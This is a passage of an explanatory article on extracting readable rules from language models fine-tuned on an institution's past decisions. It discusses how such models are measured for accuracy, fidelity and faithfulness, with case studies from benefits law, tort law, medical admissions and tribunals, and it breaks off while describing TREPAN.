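# Recovering human-readable rules from models fine-tuned on an institution's past decisions

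## How past decisions become a model, and what counts as recovering the rule

Institutions that decide many similar cases, such as insurance claims, applications, posts for moderation or documents that specialists sort, keep a decision record, which pairs each past case with the decision the institution made. A language model trained on this record can decide new cases much as the institution's staff do. The criteria are then stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text, where nobody can read them. Researchers have developed several methods for turning the weights back into rules that a person can read, check and pass on. Anyone who obtains such a rule has to find out both whether it matches the model and whether it matches the institution, and people often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

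The investment firm Bridgewater Associates compared this kind of training with writing the criteria down and giving them to a general model in a prompt. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which Bridgewater's researchers published in June 2026 on the site of Thinking Machines, the AI company whose training service they had used, covers six small tasks from an investor's day. These include judging whether a news article would interest a senior investment professional, judging whether a central bank's document signals where interest rates are heading, and identifying where the boilerplate in an email begins. Bridgewater's investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. For example, they consider an article on Donald Trump's insistence that Greenland is his irrelevant but consider one on a fall in US shares after he threatened new tariffs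 on China relevant, though both mix geopolitics with finance.

General models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 50% accuracy with a prompt that only stated the task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and recast some of the questions. For example, the models sorted news better once they could answer "relevant but uninteresting", because a small company's share offering is financial news but doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt optimisation didn't improve it. The best general model reached 78.2%. Qwen3-235B, a model with freely available weights, scored 44.8% before Bridgewater trained it on labelled examples and 84.7% afterwards.

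The researchers' explanation for the trained model's lead is that a prompt contains only what an expert can put into words, and that experts tend to have the most trouble explaining their most important judgements. The results only partly support this. Written instructions raised the general models from about 50% to the mid-70s, a much larger gain than the 6.5 points between the best prompted model (78.2%) and the trained one (84.7%). The training method also mattered a great deal. Qwen reached 73.5% with a standard recipe, below the best prompted model, and the way the training batches alternated between the six tasks added about 12 points by itself. Some of the final lead therefore comes from engineering. How much of the rest is knowledge that the experts could not have written down remains open, because Bridgewater's researchers did not report trying to turn the trained model back into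 instructions, which could have been scored against those same two models.

Bridgewater had its labels made for training rather than drawing them from an archive of old decisions. The firm first bought labels from vendors whose annotators were not experts, found that models trained on them did badly, and concluded from the models' written reasoning that many of the labels were wrong. It then trained a model on those labels, ran it over the same documents, and sent its own experts only the documents on which the model and the annotators disagreed. This saves expert time, but a mistake that the annotators made consistently would have been easy for the model to learn, and would then never have reached an expert. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, in Bridgewater's own version of the text, attributes the result to "proprietary investor-taste labels", which were the vendors'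 labels with the experts' corrections to the disputed ones.

Other institutions have trained on real archives. The US National Library of Medicine assigns subject headings to the articles in MEDLINE, its database of biomedical literature. For years it did part of this with a program that looked for trigger phrases and followed rules that people had written and refined. In *MTIX* (2024), the library announced that it had given up these readable rules for a more accurate neural network, trained on millions of citations published between 2007 and 2022 and their headings. F1, a score that combines the share of assigned headings that are correct with the share of correct headings that the program finds, rose from 58% to 74% on a sample of about 40,000 citations. (The sample comes from years that the training data also cover, and the library did not state whether it had excluded the sample from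 training.) The network recognises hip fractures in the phrase "fractures of the femur and hip", and it does not assign a heading for elephants when an abstract uses the idiom "the elephant in the room". Giustini, Amar-Zifkin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, reviewed 64 publications on the system and found that about a third of the records still need a human curator.

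An example from insurance is closer to ordinary casework. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained language models on millions of past warranty claims to recommend a corrective action from the free text of a claim. In about 80% of test cases, the recommendation nearly matched the recorded action. This figure measures how closely the models imitated past decisions, so repeating a poor decision counted as a success.

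Control is a large part of the appeal. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a model for the decisions of a single organisation, trained on its own categories and on Portuguese legal text. According to the paper, the organisation keeps its data on its own infrastructure and sets the versions, costs and thresholds itself. The paper also cites a comparison in which a classifier trained for each task was the most accurate model on almost every labelled benchmark, while swapping the criteria attached to the words "yes" and "no" changed about half of one general service's answers. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists financial judgement, hardware design and forecasting among the fields where customers have trained leading models of their own, though the company sells the training and so has an interest in the claim.

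### What training changes

A language model turns a text into numbers and uses a long series of matrix multiplications to compute a probability for every word or fragment of a word that could come next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of general text, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on the institution's cases. A program gives the model the text of a case, say a claim with its correspondence, and reads the probability that the model assigns to the recorded decision, "refuse". The program then calculates whether increasing or decreasing each adjustable weight slightly would have made "refuse" more likely, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many thousands of cases, the result is a fine-tuned model whose outputs resemble the record. Bridgewater used reinforcement learning, a variant in which the model produces several answers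 to the same case and the program strengthens those that receive an above-average reward.

Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive. An adapter avoids this: it is a small set of added weights that holds what fine-tuning changed, while the base model's weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). For each matrix W that it modifies, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

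W′ = W + γBA

If W has n rows and n columns, then B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is a small number, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives 32 as the default rank on Tinker, the company's training service. With n = 4,096 and r = 32, W has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 262,144, one sixty-fourth as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA can cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000. Training starts with B at zero, so the model's first outputs are exactly those of the base model, and A and B hold everything that fine-tuning adds.

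Training only an adapter sacrifices little performance on the amounts of data that most fine-tuning involves. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found in experiments that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fall behind when a dataset exceeds what the adapter can hold. Tinker trains only adapters, according to Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, so Bridgewater's 84.7% comes from an unchanged Qwen3-235B plus an adapter.

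Fine-tuning does not produce a readable rule, because each step only makes the desired answer more likely, and any change to the weights that does this is acceptable. The change is spread across the entries of A and B, and no entry stands for "late" or "no receipt". The adapter also cannot be interpreted on its own, because it acts only in combination with the base model's weights.

The amount learned may still be modest. Thinking Machines considers a training run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt yields one bit of information, the model has 320,000 bits to learn, while even a rank-1 adapter on a model with eight billion weights adds three million weights. By the same arithmetic, 50,000 yes-or-no decisions add at most 50,000 bits to what the case texts already contain, about as much as 6,000 characters of plain text, or two pages. A person might still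 be unable to write those two pages, because the bits select among patterns that the base model already represents, and such a pattern may have no name in English.

### Tacit knowledge and the expert systems of the 1980s

Attempts to put expert judgement into rules are much older than language models. Expert systems, which companies adopted widely in the 1980s, combined a knowledge base of if-then rules with an inference engine, a program that applied the rules to the facts of a case. MYCIN, an early example from Stanford, diagnosed infectious diseases. Such a system could show a user which rules had led to a conclusion, which a fine-tuned model cannot do. To get the rules, engineers interviewed specialists, had them think aloud over cases or sort cards into piles, and turned the results into code. This step became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck because experts were scarce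 and busy, and their accounts of their work were often incomplete.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot state, such as how to ride a bicycle. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this difficulty in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) starts from his remark.

The reason people cannot state what they know matters for extracting a rule. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that the physics of cycling can in principle be fully explained, but that riders cannot compute fast enough to use it. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects any explanation based on sheer quantity. It argues that if-then rules are discrete, whereas expert knowledge relates many continuous variables, so no number of rules can capture it.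 Its evidence is decades of work on expert systems. If the argument holds, an extracted list of rules will always fall short of the model.

It seems to prove less than that, because enough if-then rules can follow a continuous boundary as closely as anyone likes, much as a staircase with small enough steps follows a slope. But a closer fit takes more rules, and at some point the list becomes too long for people to read, so the number of rules still matters. An institution needs to know how much accuracy it loses by keeping the rule to a readable length, and it can find out only by measuring.

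*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises a separate dispute that bears on what a model can learn from written cases. Budding argued in 2025 that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense: the model has internal structure that systematically causes its behaviour and that an observer can describe in terms of meaning. On that view, an extraction method has something to find inside the model. Collins and Thorne replied in 2026 that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using knowledge that forms in conversation within small, closed groups, where language models cannot currently reach it. Many offices must have similar knowledge. If claims staff agreed over lunch to be lenient with customers after a flood, and no file mentions the flood, a model trained on the files cannot learn the reason and will at best learn something correlated with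 it, such as the postcode.

### The stated rule, actual practice and the model

An institution's stated rule is the set of criteria it says it applies, usually in a manual or policy. Its actual practice is the pattern its decisions follow. The two differ when staff make exceptions, keep habits from an older policy, or weigh factors that nobody wrote down. The decision record is evidence of actual practice, including mistakes. The fine-tuned model imitates this record, and can do so accurately without having learned the right rule. An extracted rule is any human-readable statement of criteria obtained from the model.

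Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model or rule agrees with the recorded decision. Fidelity is the share of cases in which an extracted rule agrees with the fine-tuned model's output. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what causes the model's decisions.

An invented example shows how far the scores can diverge. An insurer's manual tells staff to pay a repair claim if the customer filed it within 30 days. The insurer fine-tunes a model on past claims, and an analyst extracts from it the rule "pay if the file contains a garage's report". She tests the rule on 100 claims the model was not trained on.

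| Type of claim | Claims | Manual | Staff paid | Model paid | Extracted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time, with report | 50 | pay | 48 | 50 | pay |
| On time, no report | 20 | pay | 6 | 3 | refuse |
| Late, with report | 20 | refuse | 15 | 18 | pay |
| Late, no report | 10 | refuse | 1 | 0 | refuse |

The extracted rule agrees with the manual on 50 + 10 = 60 of the 100 claims. It agrees with the staff on the 48 claims they paid in the first row, the 14 they refused in the second, the 15 they paid in the third and the 9 they refused in the fourth, so its accuracy is 86%. It agrees with the model on 50 + 17 + 18 + 10 = 95 claims, so its fidelity is 95%.

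The score of 60 does not count against the rule, because the manual itself agrees with the staff on only 68 of the 100 claims. The analyst has discovered that the insurer pays claims based on paperwork, although its written rules are about deadlines. The scores in the table don't show whether it should, which is a question for its managers.

A rule can predict 95 of the model's 100 decisions without capturing what the model responds to, so fidelity is evidence of faithfulness but does not establish it. Files with a garage's report are also longer, and the model may be responding to length. The analyst can check by adding irrelevant correspondence to a file that has no report. If the model now decides to pay, her rule is unfaithful and will begin to fail as soon as customers send in long files without reports. The scores also depend on everyone reading the rule the same way. "A garage's report"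 is clear enough, but "adequate documentation" would leave much to the judgment of the executor, meaning whoever or whatever applies the written rule, such as a clerk, a program or another language model.

### Routes to a readable rule

An analyst can look for a rule by imitating the model's decisions. She collects its decisions on many cases, then fits a surrogate, a simple, readable model such as a decision tree, or has another language model write criteria in prose that reproduce them. This doesn't require the weights, and she can run a hundred thousand invented cases overnight, far more than a specialist in the 1980s would have answered. The resulting rule is built to match the model's decisions (fidelity), but it may not describe how the model makes them (faithfulness). If she has the weights, which Tinker's customers can download, she can also look inside the model. She can train a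 probe, a small classifier, to read a concept such as lateness from the activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a case. She can also study the adapter, which contains everything that fine-tuning changed. The easiest method is to ask the model which criteria it applies. Its answer, a self-report, will read well but may have little to do with how it decides. Nobody knows the true rule inside a model trained on real casework, so researchers often test these methods in planted-rule experiments, in which they train a known rule into a model and check whether the method recovers it.

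## Whether the model learned the institution's rule

A perfect extraction method can still return only the rule the model learned. That rule may differ from the one that produced the past decisions, even if the model is highly accurate on those cases. Researchers in AI and law showed this more than thirty years ago, on a problem small enough that they could check every part of the answer.

### A welfare benefit with six conditions

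In 1993 the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit that covers a pensioner's expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies only by meeting all six of these conditions:

1. The applicant is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
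4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

A program generated applicants and applied the conditions to them, so the correct decision was always known. Each applicant had 64 features, of which 52 were irrelevant, and half of the applicants qualified. Bench-Capon trained neural networks on 2,400 of these cases. The networks were much smaller than a language model and took numbers as input instead of text, but they learn in a similar way. They decided about 99% of new cases correctly. Bench-Capon then tested them on applicants who met every condition except possibly one, and found that they had not properly learned the age condition or the distance condition.

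*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and added two test sets, each isolating one condition. In the first, every applicant meets the other five conditions while age and gender vary, so age and gender alone determine the decision. The second does the same for distance and type of patient. Networks that scored about 99% on ordinary cases scored between 50% and 53% on the age-gender test and 50% on the patient-distance test, no better than guessing. In the 1993 experiment, the networks had approved every applicant in the distance test.

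The explanation lies in the training cases, where ineligible applicants failed an average of 4.1 of the six conditions. Someone who isn't the patient's spouse, lives abroad and has £8,000 in the bank doesn't qualify at any distance from the hospital, so a network that ignores distance still gets the case right. Four of the six conditions are enough to decide 98.95% of the cases. The other two together add about one percentage point of accuracy, or about 25 of the 2,400 training cases, and a network learns little from cases it already decides correctly.

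The same difficulty arises with language models trained on decisions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, give the example of an application that requires both residency and employment. If the applicant has no job, a mistake about residency doesn't change the decision, so a record of final decisions doesn't show which evidence mattered. They trained a language model to judge whether changing one piece of evidence could change the decision. On cases adapted from public benchmarks about contracts and eligibility rules, it was right 68% of the time, but it beat all six methods they compared it with.

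Steging and colleagues also tried more data and better-chosen data. For the better-chosen sets, they generated single-failure cases, in which each ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition. The table gives their simplest network's percentage accuracy on four tests.

| Training cases | Ordinary cases | Single-failure cases | Age-gender test | Patient-distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
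| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The 2,400 cases used in the single-failure training helped far more than twenty times as many ordinary cases. That training also lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by about three points, so an institution that looked only at overall accuracy would have picked the worse network. The two neglected conditions are not especially hard to learn. When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit to those two conditions and dropped the irrelevant features, even networks trained on ordinary cases scored 98% or more on both dedicated tests.

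A network can also learn that a condition exists but get its threshold badly wrong. After training on single-failure cases, Bench-Capon's networks scored about 98% on new cases of that kind, yet they began to approve women at about 45 and men at about 50, instead of at 60 and 65. This 15-year error lowers accuracy by only about two points, because one test case in twelve fails on age, and about a quarter of those applicants are within 15 years of the correct threshold. In the replication, the networks learned thresholds of 60 and 65 once they were trained on 50,000 single-failure cases.

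Real records may be better for learning the rule than Bench-Capon's ordinary cases, since people who plainly don't qualify seldom apply. But an institution can't count on that without checking. A readable model also needs to be checked. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023), in *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, trained a decision tree directly on 2,000 cases of the same benefit and reached 99.6% accuracy, but did not test whether the tree had found the six conditions. A tree fitted to one of the flawed networks would also leave out distance if it reproduced the network faithfully.

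### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues found the same pattern with a real statute, although a program again generated the cases. Two articles of the Dutch civil code set out when someone who has committed a wrongful act must repair the damage. In the researchers' version, this duty depends on ten yes-or-no facts, which make 1,024 possible cases, and it exists in 112 of them. One requirement is imputability, which means the act must be attributable to the person through fault, law or common opinion.

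When the training data covered all the possible cases, the networks learned the law perfectly or almost perfectly. The researchers then trained them on 500 cases, which covered about 35% of the possibilities. Accuracy was still 98% to 99% on the general test, but 91% to 94% on the 128 cases that isolate imputability. A network that always answered yes would score 87.5% on those 128 cases, because the act is imputable in 112 of them. In the other 16, the correct output is 0, but the largest network's average output was 0.875. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks largely ignored imputability.

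Imputability alone decides only those 16 of the 912 cases without a duty to repair. A training set of 500 cases, half of them without a duty, contains about four such cases. A network that made no use of imputability would still score about 99% on the general test, which is what these networks scored. A lawyer would regard imputability as one of the main elements of a tort, but its weight in the training data depends only on how often it decides a case by itself.

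### Dedicated test cases

From these experiments Steging and colleagues draw a method that works for any kind of model, because it needs only the model's answers:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary cases, and continue only if it is good enough.
2. With the help of people who know the field, design test cases that a model can get right only if it has learned one particular part of the rule.
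3. Run the model on these cases and compare its answers with the correct ones, condition by condition.

They liken this to unit testing, in which programmers check each part of a program separately, using inputs with known correct outputs. An insurer could write claims whose only flaw is arriving on day 31 and see whether the model refuses them. If the model fails on a condition, the institution can add training cases whose outcome depends on it.

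Experts can write tests only for conditions that somebody can name, so the tests cover the stated rule much better than the unwritten habits that make extraction worthwhile. A failed test may mean that the model missed the condition, or that it correctly learned that staff don't enforce it. Finding out which requires checking the recorded decisions on similar cases or asking the staff.

Recent tests on language models give similar results. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained adapters for a small language model on 3,000 invented procurement scenarios with a known policy. The model has to withdraw a prepared action, such as a purchase order, when the facts that justify it no longer hold, unless an alternative justification survives. On scenarios built to include surviving alternatives, one fine-tuned model agreed with the policy on 84% of decisions. But it wrongly withdrew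 26 of the 34 actions that tested the exception, even though its prompt stated the exception and gave a worked example. Two earlier models, trained on a smaller sample without surviving alternatives, made the same mistake 15 and 16 times. Three models trained on a richer set that included some surviving alternatives each got at most one of the 34 wrong. The richer set differed in other ways too, and Abouzahra trained each model only once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement.

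Training can also weaken a rule that the base model already applied. Abouzahra's policy prohibits certain combinations of actions and requires the model to scale back the last action in such a combination. No training case contained such a combination. The base model scaled back the right action in 20 of 40 tests. Of the four fine-tuned models, two never did so, one did so once, and one did so nine times. The base model ran at lower numerical precision, so the comparison is not exact. An institution whose manual contains a rule for rare emergencies should not assume that a model trained on ordinary years will follow it, even with the manual in its prompt.

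Dedicated cases can mislead if they are all constructed in the same way. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of cases from Chinese criminal judgments. In each pair, the facts of one case establish the charge, while a language model has rewritten the facts of the other so that one legally decisive condition no longer holds. The rewritten cases are equivalent to single-failure cases. Two models fine-tuned on the pairs with adapters scored about 99% on unseen pairs.

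The researchers then gave the models cases from two other collections and gradually removed the evidence until the texts contained the accusation and nothing to support it. Accuracy fell to about 50%. When the evidence was insufficient, the models still found the charge established 94% to 97% of the time. One of the base models had made that mistake in 85% of such cases from one collection and 63% from the other, so training had made the mistake more common in that model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned some peculiarity of how the pairs were constructed, but they did not identify it. The models' 99% accuracy on cases that differ in one condition did not show that they were weighing evidence.

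*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that receive the rule together with the case. If changing one fact changes the decision, the model is sensitive to that fact, but it could still be following a pattern learned from the template. A stricter test keeps the facts fixed and changes the rule. Researchers can't run this test on a model with the rule in its weights, because they can't edit a rule they haven't found. The practical substitute is to have different people write the test cases, in different styles, and to include some real cases.

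### Faults in the decision record

In the welfare and tort experiments, every recorded decision followed from the rule. Many decisions in real casework do not, and a model that imitates the record well will also reproduce the decisions that broke the rule.

The best-known example is St George's Hospital Medical School in London. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. He wanted to save work and make the choices more consistent. He studied how staff selected applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all of the initial screening. The program gave women and applicants from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic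 record. The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or ethnic origin.

The program was a success by its designer's measure, but its high agreement with the record was evidence that it had copied the discrimination along with everything else. According to Lowry and Macpherson, it introduced no new bias and reproduced what was already in the selections. The application form didn't ask about race, but the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. A language model that reads whole files will also find names and birthplaces in most of them.

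St George's also shows that a readable rule does no good if nobody reads it. Franglen's program, which was not a trained network, was open to inspection, but many of the staff had no idea what it contained, and those who knew did not report the bias. Two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, finally informed the Commission in December 1986. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that most of his colleagues ostracised him and that he was told he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. An institution that extracts the rule it actually follows may not welcome the result, and it would do well to decide beforehand who will see it.

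The problem was wider than one program. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, after allowing for qualifications and some other factors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the names. A model trained on decisions like these could reach high accuracy partly by using surnames.

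An institution often learns how a case turned out only if it decided the case in a particular way, which researchers call the problem of selective labels. St George's interviewed about a quarter of its applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those. It could watch how its own students progressed, but it learned nothing comparable about the 1,500 or so people a year whom it turned down on paper. If selectors wrongly believed that applicants with a certain background made poor doctors, and rejected them all, the school's files would never contain a counterexample. A lender has the same problem with the borrowers it refuses. Measuring the model's accuracy cannot reveal such a mistake, because it compares the model's output with the institution's decision, not with how rejected applicants would have done if accepted. More cases of the same kind would not help either. The institution would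 have to accept some applicants it would normally reject, or find out how the people it rejected did elsewhere.

**Inconsistent decisions.** When staff decide similar cases differently, no consistent rule can match all of their decisions. At the invented insurer in the previous section, staff were divided on all four types of claim. A rule that uses only the deadline and the garage's report must treat all claims of one type alike, so it is most accurate when it matches the majority decision for each type. The analyst's extracted rule already did this, so no other rule of this kind can exceed its 86% accuracy. The 14 decisions out of 100 that it didn't match might be arbitrary, or might depend on something besides the deadline and the report.

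Paulino-Passos and Toni compared three ways of handling such contradictions in models that decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. On data about whether American defendants reoffended within two years, one of their models had an average accuracy of 49% when they kept the contradictory cases, 57% when they deleted them, and 64% when they gave all cases with the same description the majority outcome. Taking the majority is therefore a sensible default, but it erases the evidence that the cases had different outcomes. They also found contradictions in the welfare-benefit data, even though the six conditions settle every case there, because the model's description of the cases was too coarse. An institution that finds opposite decisions in two like cases should therefore check whether the description is missing a fact before it blames its staff.

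**Changes of policy.** A long record usually mixes decisions made under different rules. Bench-Capon's benefit uses the British pension ages of 1993, when the age for women was 60. That age began to rise in 2010 and reached 65 in 2018, so a record from 2005 to 2020 would contain women of 62 who qualified and others who did not, distinguished only by the date. A model trained on undated files could only learn an average of the two policies, which nobody ever applied. With dated files it might learn both, and an analyst would have to make sure she was extracting the current one. Training only on recent cases avoids the mixture but leaves fewer of the rare cases a model needs to learn a condition it would otherwise neglect.

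### Several rules that fit one record

Even a large, consistent and fair record may fit more than one rule. Two rules can differ in accuracy by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree. The full tort law and a version without imputability disagree on 16 of the 1,024 possible cases, so their accuracy across all the cases can differ by at most 1.6 percentage points. If the record contained none of those 16 cases, it could not be used to tell the two rules apart.

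Researchers can create this situation deliberately. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes tasks with a planted signal that agreed with the right answer throughout training. Models that wrote out their reasoning step by step were almost perfect on new cases of the same kind, but nobody could tell from those scores which rule the models were using. When the researchers broke the link between the signal and the answer, accuracy collapsed, and the models often gave the answer the signal pointed to.

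Real casework contains such signals without anyone planting them. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The researchers trained models to predict whether a claim succeeded from summaries of the tribunal's written judgments. Judges write these judgments after deciding the case, so phrases such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the result. The researchers used a language model to pick out 200 suspect phrases from the 5,000 that their best simple classifier relied on.

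The classifier's macro-F1, which weights each type of outcome equally, was 62.3 with all 5,000 phrases, 56.1 with only the 200 suspect phrases, and 61.6 after retraining without them. Law doctoral students who saw the same summaries scored about 51. Removing the suspect phrases barely changed the classifier's score, but it could change the rule extracted from it. A caseworker following a rule from the classifier that had all the phrases might have to look for signs of the judge's conclusion, which she won't have when a new claim arrives.

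Watson and colleagues take the 61.6 as a sign that the model can find genuine legal signal once the giveaways are gone. But many giveaways probably remained, since a law professor who checked 30 phrases agreed with the language model's sorting only 53% of the time. One of the suspect phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", looks more like the name of a type of claim than a leaked result. The experiment does show that a classifier can lose its most suspicious cues with little change in its score.

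An institution can address this by looking for cases on which the plausible rules disagree. If its record contains such cases, it can examine them separately instead of averaging them with the rest. If not, its experts can decide invented ones. The insurer in the previous section could ask its claims staff about a thin file with a garage's report and a thick file without one. If the staff disagree about such cases, the institution doesn't yet have a rule for them, and the model's decisions on them come from its training, not from any policy. The same ambiguity returns at the next stage, because several extracted rules can fit one model, just as several rules can fit the record.

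## Decision trees and rule lists fitted to the model's answers

Psychologists were fitting readable rules to people's decisions long before anyone did the same for a neural network. Their rules were usually linear formulas, which multiply each fact about a case by a fixed weight and add up the results. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* traces the idea to Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who suggested in 1923 that such a formula could reveal what was on the minds of corn judges. The psychologists' results matter for fine-tuned models because they show that a formula may imitate a judge's decisions well and still reveal little about the judge.

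### Formulas that imitate a judge

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The clinicians saw each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then compared the ratings and the formulas' predictions with those diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Of the 29 formulas, 25 did better than the clinician whose ratings they were fitted to.

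Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or bored clinician may rate the same scores differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. But a linear formula also loses any sound judgement that isn't linear, such as noticing that two scores mean more together than apart. An equation separates the two effects:

formula's correlation − clinician's correlation = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

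Rₛ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the formula's, 0.77 for the typical clinician. Rₑ is the correlation between the best possible linear formula and the diagnoses (0.46), G is the correlation between that formula and the clinician's (0.68), and C measures the sound judgement that no linear formula can capture (0.08). With these values, removing the clinician's inconsistency raises the correlation with the diagnoses by about 0.07, and losing the non-linear judgement lowers it by about 0.05. The average rating of all 29 clinicians had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that average had only 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. A language model trained on the decisions of many staff probably resembles the average more than one clinician, so an institution shouldn't expect a simplified rule to be more accurate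 than the model merely because the rule is consistent.

Dawes studied a graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon in 1971. For each student, he had an entrance-test score, an undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of the undergraduate college. He compared several ways of predicting how teachers would rate the students some years later.

| Prediction | Correlation with teachers' later ratings |
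|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 |
| Formula fitted to the committee's ratings | 0.25 |
| Formula fitted to the teachers' later ratings | 0.38 |
| Formulas with random weights, on average | 0.39 |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 |

The committee's figure is uncertain because its rating scale kept changing and Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students. All the students had been good enough to be admitted, which tends to lower every correlation in the table.

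Dawes at first agreed with Goldberg that the formula had extracted the committee's policy from its erratic decisions. He later wrote "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). An assistant had generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, constrained only so that each fact counted in the right direction, and on average they beat the formula fitted to the committee. On Goldberg's clinical task, random weights reached 0.30, nearly matching the 0.31 of the formulas derived from experts. A formula can therefore outperform the experts it imitates while containing little of their expertise beyond whether each fact counts for or against an applicant.

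A close fit doesn't show what form the judge's rule takes, either. In an early planted-rule experiment, described in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer programmed a computer to make decisions by 11 known procedures, five of which matched what members of an admissions committee said they did. One procedure multiplied the facts together, yet a linear formula, which only adds, reproduced its decisions with a correlation of 0.88. Anyone who saw only the decisions would probably have concluded that the judge was adding the facts together.

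Rorer found that the approximation fails when one fact reverses the effect of another, and he thought real examples were rare. The welfare benefit from the previous section provides an example. Living 60 miles from the hospital helps an applicant whose spouse is an out-patient but disqualifies one whose spouse is an in-patient. No single weight on distance can express this, but a decision tree can test the type of patient first and then apply a different distance test on each branch.

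### Querying a network or taking it apart

Researchers began extracting rules from neural networks in the late 1980s. In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a classification that researchers still use, mostly to sort methods by how much they use the network's internal workings. Its other criteria are the form of the rules, whether the method needs a special kind of network or training, the quality of the rules and how much computation the method takes.

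Pedagogical methods submit cases to the network, collect its decisions and fit rules to the pairs, without examining the network's internals. Decompositional methods write a rule for each unit, one of the small calculating elements that make up the network, and chain the rules together until they connect the original inputs to the final decision. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. For example, Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, fits a decision tree to the behaviour of each unit, then substitutes the trees into one another until only the original inputs remain. The result is as hard to read as the network, so another program has to simplify the logic.

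*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers that proposed such methods and found that most of the methods suit only networks with few layers. Decompositional methods usually assume that a unit is either on or off, and many search through combinations of inputs, which multiply exponentially as the number of inputs grows. Nobody could apply them unit by unit to a language model with billions of weights, although researchers have built rules from larger signals inside such models, as a later section describes. Pedagogical methods need only the model's answers, so they work as readily on a language model as on a small network, provided someone can describe the cases in terms a tree can use.

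### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, the best-known pedagogical method, in the mid-1990s. TREPAN produces a decision tree, a flowchart in which each internal node is a question about the case and each leaf is a decision. It fits the tree to the network's decisions instead of the recorded decisions that an ordinary tree-learning program uses, and it can query the network on any number of new cases.

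1. **Relabel the training cases.** The network decides every case in the training data, and its decisions replace the recorded ones.
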